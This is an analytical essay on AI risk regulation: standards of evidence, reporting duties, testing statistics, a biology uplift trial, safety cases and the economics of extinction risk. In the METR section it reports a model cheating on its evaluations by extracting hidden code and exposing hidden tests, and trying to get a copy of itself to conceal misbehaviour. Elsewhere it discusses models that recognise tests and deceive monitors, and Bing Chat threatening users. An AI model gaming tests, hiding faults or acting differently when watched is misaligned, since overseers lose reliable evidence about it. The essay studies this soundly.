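The group published a much more specific account in 2025, adding three co-authors and listing its members' industry ties. The account starts with how fields differ in the evidence they accept. Health officials usually look for randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also rely on theoretical forecasts. AI has no settled practice. It also lacks medicine's formal systems for grading how far to trust a finding, and has little beyond peer review and the judgement of expert panels.

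The group accepts that some harms are well established, such as scams, sexual images made without consent, and biased or unreliable output. It considers the evidence partial for AI-enabled biological attacks, mass unemployment and loss of control. Casado would presumably treat partial evidence as a reason to leave the law unchanged, but the group thinks governments should respond to the experts' disagreement by gathering more evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, make companies disclose their safety practices to the public, and collect reports of harm after release. They could also protect outside researchers from legal action, because testing how easily criminals could misuse a model often requires getting round its safeguards, which breaches most companies' terms of service.

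The group also recommends looking at marginal risk. If a novice with a search engine has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen and a novice with a chatbot has a 1.5% chance, the chatbot's marginal risk is half a percentage point. This is a sensible way to study misuse, but it is less helpful for loss of control. A search engine can't escape its operators, so the marginal risk of an AI system doing so is the same as its total risk.

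The group warns that people have used evidence-based policy to justify inaction before. It cites tobacco companies, which played up inconclusive studies, and fossil fuel companies, which misled the public about warming that their own scientists expected.

### What a high standard of proof overlooks

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential. But they argue that the existing evidence about AI does not fairly represent its dangers, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will keep missing the same kinds of harm.

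Companies decide what outsiders learn about their AI systems. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never publicly explained what had caused it, so other developers couldn't learn from it.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, and anyone can check that it doesn't. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or lower intelligence, which a test for insults won't detect. Researchers also tend to test for the prejudices they know. Most of them work in a few countries, and a bias test that covers race and gender in America may not measure caste bias in India.

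There is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes made engineers readier to dismiss warnings. But they were not strong evidence of safety, because a craft with a 10% chance of failing on each flight will complete nine in a row about 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

Financial ties to industry are another concern. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of the academic computer scientists it examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their funding. Companies can also influence officials directly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to American regulators, describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity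 of what they submit.

The first and third of these points, on disclosure and on precedent, seem the strongest. Casper and colleagues also cite a finding that influential machine-learning papers value performance far more than users' rights, but a paper on making models faster is not evidence that they are safe, so it hardly distorts the picture of risk. Some biases probably make AI look more dangerous than it is, since an experiment in which a model deceives its testers makes the news, while one in which it behaves well may never be published. Casper and colleagues do establish that a lack of evidence for a harm should reassure us less than it seems to, especially where nobody was in a position to look, but not that the unseen harms are large.

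### Why a reporting duty needs less proof than a ban

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to delay a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules reduce the ignorance.

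They list 15 process measures that a government could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are real. The table gives some of them.

| Measure | What others would learn |
|---|---|
| Register frontier systems with the government, released or not | Which systems exist |
| Have an independent body assess the risks and publish its methods | Whether the company's own tests hold up |
| Report on uses and effects after release | Which harms appear in practice |
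| Report serious incidents promptly | What goes wrong, and how often |
| Record how to shut a system down | Whether anyone has a plan |
| Protect whistleblowers | What a company has left out of its reports |

Most of Casper and colleagues' 15 proposals would require companies to write things down. Without such a requirement, a company has a reason not to, because lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible defect may end up in front of a jury. Casper and colleagues would use the courts to reverse this incentive. If one developer has documented its tests for biological misuse and its rival has not, a court could compare the two and hold the missing documentation against the rival.

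A duty of this kind should need less proof than a ban partly because it costs less, as with the preparations that Winter and Bullock propose. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage. By the threshold rule, a ban that costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent the disaster is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 5%. A reporting duty that costs $10 million and would prevent only 1 in 20 such disasters is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2%, since 0.05 × 0.2% × $100 billion is $10 million.

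The figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds illustrates how reporting can be justified with less evidence than a ban. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should support the reports and oppose the ban. Reporting still needs some evidence, so someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, like the more optimistic of the regulator's advisers, should oppose both.

A mistaken reporting duty is also easier to discover than a mistaken ban, because officials learn little while a ban is in place. If they make companies report incidents for five years and nothing serious turns up, the reports give them a reason to drop the rule.

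The line between process and substance is less clear in practice. By adding a sentence, a legislature can turn a duty to test a model, which is process, into a duty to pass the test before release, which is substance. SB 1047 included both process, in its safety plans, and substance, in its prohibition on releasing models with an unreasonable risk. A person could consistently have supported the safety plans without the prohibition, but Newsom could only sign or veto the whole bill.

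Process rules can also be expensive. Casper and colleagues answer that the big developers have already publicly promised to do many of these things. That works for OpenAI or Google but not for a small firm that has promised nothing. Casper and colleagues also defend the cost and computing thresholds that Newsom disliked, since governments may have no better way to identify risky systems until they can evaluate them well. They admit that model size is a poor guide to danger when deciding what to ban. If it only determines who must register, the worst result is that a few companies fill in forms unnecessarily. European law already limits this kind of burden. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that EU regulators must keep their demands proportionate to their aims, so an expensive test that reveals little could be unlawful.

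Another worry is that people will use the reports to push for stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would work only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't need protecting from information. They are mostly right, but raw reports can mislead people. Readers can't judge whether five hundred incidents is alarming without knowing whether they came from a million uses or ten billion, so a reporting duty should cover how much people use a system as well as how it fails.

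### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves the choice to governments.

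In the 2025 edition, the danger of acting early was that a measure might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The new wording adds the danger that a bad measure may last. The Delaney Clause showed that this danger is real, but legislators can reduce it by giving a law an expiry date. They have no equivalent remedy if they wait too long and the harm is irreversible.

In June 2025, Newsom's experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which takes no position on any particular bill. In it, Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should include not only observed harm but also historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with considerable accuracy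 decades ago.

They also recommend rules that generate evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". Developers know their systems best, so the state should draw on what they disclose and let outsiders check it. Major developers still had much to disclose in 2024, when they scored an average of 31% on a transparency index for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects on society.

Finally, they consider the harm that waiting can do. A British government review of climate change estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world output a year and that failing to act would eventually cost at least 5%. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusting community. In 1988 a student's runaway program compromised 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day, but the weaknesses it exposed remained and became very hard to fix.

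The first and last of these arguments are weaker for AI than they look. The predictions about bombs and carbon dioxide came from well-tested physics, and no comparable theory predicts the goals or behavior of a more capable AI system. The comparisons show that people can foresee a harm without observing it, but not that anyone has done so for AI. No one has produced credible equivalents of the 1% and the 5% either. The historical cases are also one-sided. They include failures to regulate in time and rules that worked, such as seat belts and building codes, but no rules that proved unnecessary, such as the warning label on saccharin.

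The second argument holds up better, and events supported it within months. Bommasani and colleagues note that evidence of some severe risks had grown since the veto, and even between their March 2025 draft and the final version in June. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards for the same reason during 2025. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and much of the evidence that followed came from the companies' own tests, which they mostly published by choice.

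These companies also used a low standard of proof. They added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models could help a novice build a weapon, without waiting for a demonstration. Extra safeguards cost much less than cancelling a product, so we can't infer from this what the companies would accept as grounds for a ban.

### Are the probabilities too weak to use?

Sceptics have a better argument than "nobody has been hurt yet", which is that forecasts of human extinction by AI are unreliable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published while SB 1047 was before the legislature. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a doubter with past cases, a tested theory or personal judgement, and that none of these is convincing for extinction by AI.

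An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the danger from giant asteroids without having seen one hit the Earth, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know the physics that links size to frequency. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, which follow no such law. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a months-long tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

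Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best forecasting record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on rare events, and then only slightly. By a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident which forecaster was better. This is a strong reason not to take "1%" literally when the truth might be one in a million, but a weaker reason to doubt larger numbers. By the same formula, a forecaster who never went below 10% could be detected after around ten thousand forecasts, although a good record on elections would still not show that she understood AI.

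They suspect that the published figures are too high, since people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Casper and colleagues suspect that the published evidence makes AI look too safe. Both could be right, because the figures are opinions about future disasters, while Casper and colleagues are discussing measurements of present systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should refuse to restrict AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

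A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. The regulator also can't avoid an estimate by declining to write one down. If she rejects both advisers' estimates and approves the system, she is acting as she would if she believed the chance of catastrophe was below her 1% limit.

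Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still say that the two choices need different justifications, because a halt, unlike a release, uses state power against somebody. That is a serious position, but it rests on a view about who should bear the burden of proof rather than on the unreliability of forecasts. It also leaves out the people who would be harmed. Liberal states routinely stop people from imposing grave risks on others without their consent, sometimes before every reasonable person accepts the size of the risk. Asking for policies that help even if the danger is negligible also excludes every policy that is worthwhile only if the danger is substantial, and nobody knows whether it is.

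### What the camps still dispute

Researchers disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped to write the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan advised on it. Narayanan also belongs to the group that called for mandatory disclosure in 2025. None of the four thinks governments must wait for proof before asking companies what they are building. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers from many countries agree on, recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence. Casado's position is harder to reconcile with the researchers' views, because he would delay new rules until the risks have been measured, and officials would use some of those rules to measure them.

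These researchers disagree about burdensome restrictions, such as a halt to training or a ban on publishing a model's files. Bommasani's group wants strong evidence of the risk first. Casper and colleagues think weak evidence may be a reason to delay such restrictions, but not a conclusive one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the available evidence is far from sufficient to justify them. None of them says what finding would be enough.

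Many proposals try to avoid waiting for proof of harm by making developers prove safety. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) identifies their common reasoning, that companies know more about their models than regulators do. Companies do know more about how a model was trained and which tests it failed, but neither they nor regulators know whether people could recover from losing control of the model. Shifting the burden of proof makes companies reveal what they know, but when nobody can answer a question, the outcome depends on how much proof is required.

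*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that whoever demands evidence should justify the amount, given how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. Where the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, an assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under each. In the regulator's case, a full release is reasonable if the risk is 1 in 1,000 but reckless if it is 1 in 10, while a permanent ban is justified only at the higher estimate. A small, supervised trial might be acceptable under both, unless the danger arises as soon as the system is switched on.

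Bommasani's group suggests agreeing in advance on which evidence would trigger which response, as governments do for natural disasters. An optimist and a pessimist might both sign a rule that halts releases if a controlled trial shows that a model helps novices make a dangerous virus, since the optimist expects never to see that result. They would have more trouble agreeing on a rule for loss of control, because the optimist will want an unmistakable sign before anything stops, and the pessimist thinks that by then it may be too late to prevent it.

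## How far can testing remove the doubt, and when is it worth waiting?

A system that has passed every test may still be dangerous. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when there were more tests and they more closely resembled real use. Statisticians have a simple rule for the best case, in which the tests are independent and exactly like real use.

Suppose a system fails any single test with probability p. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

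(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To get it down to one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

Surgeons use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors to remember it whenever they read about an operation with no complications so far. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be 3%. For small numbers of trials, the exact equation works better than 3/n. Using it, the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights give an upper bound of about 28% on the chance of failure per flight.

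A bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests for each of three kinds of failure and finds none. Adding the three bounds gives 0.9%, but the bound on the combined failure rate is only 0.3%, because a system close to the limit on all three would almost certainly have failed at least one test.

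We also have to multiply the failure rate by the number of uses. If people hold ten million conversations a day with a chatbot, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable when the failure is a bad recipe. But if a failure could kill thousands of people, a developer might want less than a 1 in 100 chance of even one failure over ten million uses. That would require a failure rate below one in a billion, and it would take about three billion tests without a failure to support that claim.

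### Why AI tests show less than this

AI tests are rarely independent. If 3,000 prompts are variations on 30 situations, and the system treats every variation alike, they provide only as much evidence as 30 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. The evidence is even weaker if the developer found failures, retrained the system on them and ran the same tests again, because a clean second run may show only that the system has learned those particular answers.

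Real use also differs from the tests because criminals look for failures that most users would find only by accident. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a system's safeguards, 3,000 random tests will probably miss all such prompts, but someone who tries 10,000 different prompts has a 63% chance of finding one.

The most awkward problem is that a system may recognise a test and behave differently. The effect is easiest to see with a Bayesian version of the rule, which combines the test record with what somebody believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* develops a rule of this kind. Suppose the regulator's more worried adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is of a dangerous kind that misbehaves 1% of the time, and that otherwise it never misbehaves. A dangerous system would get through 300 tests without misbehaving only about 5% of the time,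 so a clean record should lower his estimate from 10% to about 0.5%.

Now suppose he thinks that half of all dangerous systems would detect the tests and behave well throughout. The same clean record lowers his estimate only from 10% to about 5.5%. Ten million more tests of the same kind would never lower it below about 5.3%, because a dangerous system that detects the tests passes them just as a safe one does.

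### A trial that could not find a doubling

Even a careful experiment can leave the main question open. Language models do very well on written biology tests, beating experts on some, and many people worry they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put beginners in a real laboratory to see whether the models helped.

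The study's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks.

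Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters, making no difference, or multiplying that chance by more than two and a half.

There were signs that the models helped a little. People in the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days earlier. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the one they registered in advance.

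The trial was too small for the effect it was meant to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance would take at least 600 people. Detecting smaller effects would take far more people. In the earlier example of marginal risk, a chatbot raised a novice's chance of making a pathogen from 1% to 1.5%. Detecting that increase would take about 12,000 novices, each with weeks of laboratory time.

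The difference between the written tests and the laboratory results is more informative than the headline finding. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to spot such mistakes. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The written tests had probably made AI look more dangerous than it was for these users, so tests don't always understate the danger of real use.

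This result is not very reassuring. A more skilled user might get more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, they supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The research also lagged behind the models, since two new ones came out before the eight weeks were over and the results appeared six months later.

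### A system that cheated on its tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had a different difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its usual measure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) found that the result depended almost entirely on how it scored the model's cheating.

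The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others its early submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
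| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

At the top of the middle interval, the model could do a job that would take a person more than five years full-time. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

More data wouldn't fully settle which row is right, because the rows measure different things. The first row is closest to what an employer wants to know, since an employee who steals the answer key hasn't done the work. Someone worried about loss of control might care more about what the system can achieve by breaking rules. But stealing the key doesn't show that the system could have worked out the answer, so the last row overstates its skill at the tasks.

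METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, using a good deal of judgement where its measurement was inadequate. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

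METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since that model could have learned to hide them. This concern is reasonable, because OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reasoning about the test environment.

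A regulator who accepts this argument may have to count an absence of faults against a system, just as she would count faults. She therefore needs another way to tell an honest system from one that has learned to hide its faults, such as records of its training or of how it behaved inside the company. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the question, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

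### What a safety case can claim

Since no single test is enough, engineers in other dangerous industries write a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. For systems too advanced for people to judge, the developer might one day rely on assessments by other AI systems that have earned trust.

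The argument from inability is the easiest to support, and METR's conclusion about automated research is roughly of this kind. But a developer who relies on it has to make the case again for each more capable model, and must eventually argue from control or good behaviour instead. A system's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence for those two arguments most.

A safety case is usually weaker than its individual steps. If it depends on five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 77%. Backup safeguards reduce the risk. Two barriers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. That condition is doubtful for AI, because a system that can deceive its testers may also be able to deceive its monitors.

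People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the Nimrod's safety case full of errors. The people responsible had tended to assume that the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had been flying for more than thirty years.

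A safety case can't rule out a catastrophe. Its advantage over a bare probability is that critics can challenge specific parts of it. The regulator's two advisers may never agree on the odds, but they might agree that the whole argument depends on one monitoring system, and that somebody should spend a month trying to get past it.

### What is a test worth?

Waiting that month has drawbacks, so the regulator needs to know whether the answer is worth the wait. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much a decision improves, on average, if one learns something before making it.

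In the earlier threshold example, the harm costs 100 and a restriction that prevents it costs 2. If the chance that the system is dangerous is 5%, allowing it has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so without a test the regulator restricts it at a cost of 2. With a perfect test, she would restrict it only if it is dangerous, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The test is therefore worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9.

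Now suppose the test misses 20% of dangerous systems and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If she follows its result, there are four possibilities:

| System and test result | Probability | What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, test detects it | 4% | Restricted | 0.08 |
| Dangerous, test misses it | 1% | Harm | 1.00 |
| Safe, false alarm | 9.5% | Restricted | 0.19 |
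| Safe, test passes it | 85.5% | Allowed | 0 |

The total is 1.27, so this test is worth about 0.73. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 1% of cases in which the test misses a real danger.

A somewhat worse test would be useless to her. If it missed 40% of dangerous systems, the chance of danger after a pass would still be about 2.3%, above the 2% threshold, so she would restrict the system whatever the result. With these figures, the same is true of any test that misses more than about 35% of dangerous systems. Developers who want their tests to change anyone's mind therefore have a strong reason to find out how often a dangerous system could pass them.

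The value also depends on what she believed before the test:

| Chance of danger before the test | Choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Allow | About 0.1 | 0 |
| 2% | Either | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| 5% | Restrict | 1.9 | 0.73 |
| 10% | Restrict | 1.8 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows are the estimates of the regulator's two advisers. Neither would gain anything from the imperfect test, because the optimist would allow the system even after an alarm and the pessimist would restrict it even after a pass. The test is useful only to somebody in between, such as a regulator who averages the two estimates and gets about 5%. If both sides in a dispute show little interest in the next round of tests, this may be why, and neither side is necessarily closed-minded. A much better test would be useful to both.

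A pause for testing is worthwhile only if it produces the test and costs less than the test is worth. Suppose each year of waiting costs 0.2 in salaries and delayed benefits. At a 5% chance of danger, the imperfect test is worth waiting for if it takes three years but not if it takes four. If there is only a 50% chance that the research produces a test, the value of waiting for it halves to about 0.37, and she should wait less than two years. A pause with no plan for learning anything is worth nothing by this measure, though it may still delay the harm.

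### When a choice can't be undone

Two 1974 papers showed why waiting can be right even when the best estimate favours going ahead. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its costs are uncertain. Claude Henry reached the same result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. If people will know more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Anyone who decides now on best estimates alone ignores that value and will take the irreversible step too often.

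With the same costs but a 1% chance of danger, a regulator following the threshold rule would allow the system, at an expected cost of 1. But if waiting a year, at a cost of 0.2, would reveal whether the system is dangerous, her expected cost would fall to 0.2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.22.

That reasoning applies if release is permanent, as it is when a company publishes a model's files. If she could instead recall the system after a year, with only a tenth of the harm done, releasing it at once would have an expected loss of 0.01 × (10 + 2) = 0.12. She should then release it and watch, because she can reverse her decision, even though the odds are the same.

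A halt can be irreversible too. If it lets a reckless rival take a lasting lead, or if legislators pass a ban that is never repealed, the regulator loses a choice. The argument then supports whichever option leaves more choices open, which may not be the halt. Deaths caused by delaying a medicine are also permanent, but they count as part of the harm from waiting. They therefore belong in the 0.2, which is far too low if many people would die.

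Arrow and Fisher assume that knowledge arrives while the choice is still open. The British writer David Collingridge doubted that it usually does. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harm well enough to know what to change. He recalled that when cars were new, a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from the roads. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

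Collingridge recommended choosing technologies, and ways of using them, that remain easy to correct, rather than trying to forecast better or holding back. For AI, this might mean offering a new model only through the company's own servers at first, or making sure a hospital can still function when its AI system is off. Such measures cost money every year, so firms tend to drop them once the technology seems reliable.

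Sceptics of a pause also object that some knowledge comes only from building. Nobody could have measured GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating before the model existed. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but still greatly overestimated how many people would finish. If the important facts about a more powerful system can be learned only by building it, pausing beforehand would remove little of the doubt.

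The objection is strong against waiting for a theory that will settle everything in advance, but weaker against pausing before release, because a company can first build a system and study it in the laboratory, as biologists did with recombinant DNA. That helps only if the system can't do harm inside the laboratory, and one that deceives its monitors might.

It also assumes that researchers have already learned what they can from existing systems. METR's report suggests they haven't, because METR lacked the access it needed to check whether a model was hiding anything. A pause in building would give researchers time to study such questions in existing models and to improve tests that miss too much. It is uncertain how far their findings would apply to a much more capable successor, and the uncertainty grows with the gap in capability.

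### How much risk would an economist accept?

All these calculations take the harm and the benefits as given. Several economists have tried to estimate both for AI, and to calculate how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. In his model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is 10. Judging by what American agencies spend to save lives, a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they value extra consumption less and staying alive more.

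How soon they get there depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility). At 2 or more, well-being approaches a limit as consumption grows.

| Risk aversion | How long to use the AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
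|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so in all three cases people should never start. A disagreement between 1% and 2% is tiny by the standards of AI forecasting, but it can change the answer from forty years of use to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

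The acceptable risk is higher if AI also saves lives. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) reports that even at a coefficient of 3, people should accept a 25% risk of extinction in return for halving death rates. He reasons that it makes no difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills her, so only her total risk of dying matters to her. That may be right for someone who thinks only about her own survival, but it leaves out what many people find worst about extinction, which is the loss of everything their children and later generations might have had.

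Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter answer. They imagine AI that takes over the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with a one-off chance of killing everyone at the start. With a discount rate of 3% a year and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, a planner acting for everyone would accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. That limit rises to about 45% with a coefficient of 1 (log utility) and falls to about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behavior give values above 1.

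The tolerable risk depends just as much on the assumed level of present consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their published results fit a present level of about 47,000 times subsistence, as if a person could survive on about a dollar a year. At that level and a risk aversion of 1.5, people already have nearly all the well-being that consumption can provide, so growth adds almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. If present consumption were 16 times subsistence, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's paper, and the same formula would put the tolerable risk at about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore poor evidence that ordinary economic reasoning requires near-certainty about safety.

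Growiec and Prettner also consider delayed dangers. If extinction were certain, their planner would accept it only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept growing with consumption, the planner would never go ahead. They also point out that the people who decide, such as company heads, may be much more willing to gamble than the average person.

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk rather than simply accept it or give up the technology. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American agencies put on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

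His baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would cut it from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, even if people care nothing for future generations. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

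This leaves the regulator's advisers disagreeing as much as before. With Jones's other baseline figures, a person who puts the risk at 0.1% should spend nothing, while one who puts it at 2% should spend 23% of output a year. Even with log utility, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Their calculation assumes that the money removes the risk entirely, so it measures what safety would be worth, not whether spending can achieve it.

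Jones includes the effect of spending, but he has no measurements to base it on. If spending a year's output removed 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best spending would fall from 15.8% to 7.2% of output. If it removed only 10%, the best spending would be zero. If it removed 80%, the best spending would also fall, to 12.5%, because less money would be needed. Governments could learn something about how well spending reduces risk from a research programme costing a tiny fraction of 1% of output. By Jones's figures, that programme would be worth paying for before they committed a sixth of output.

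## What have governments and AI developers chosen?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union makes developers prove that a frontier model is safe before they build it. In the fourteen months to December 2026, campaigners asked for a similar requirement, developers made conditional promises and rewrote them, several legislatures ordered companies to disclose more, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord. Three questions help compare these choices: who has to prove what, what developers may do while nobody knows the answer, and what finding would change the rule.

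### Proof before superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports its development and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that it "will be done safely and controllably" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, soon reported in its newsletter that the statement had more than 50,000 signatures. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

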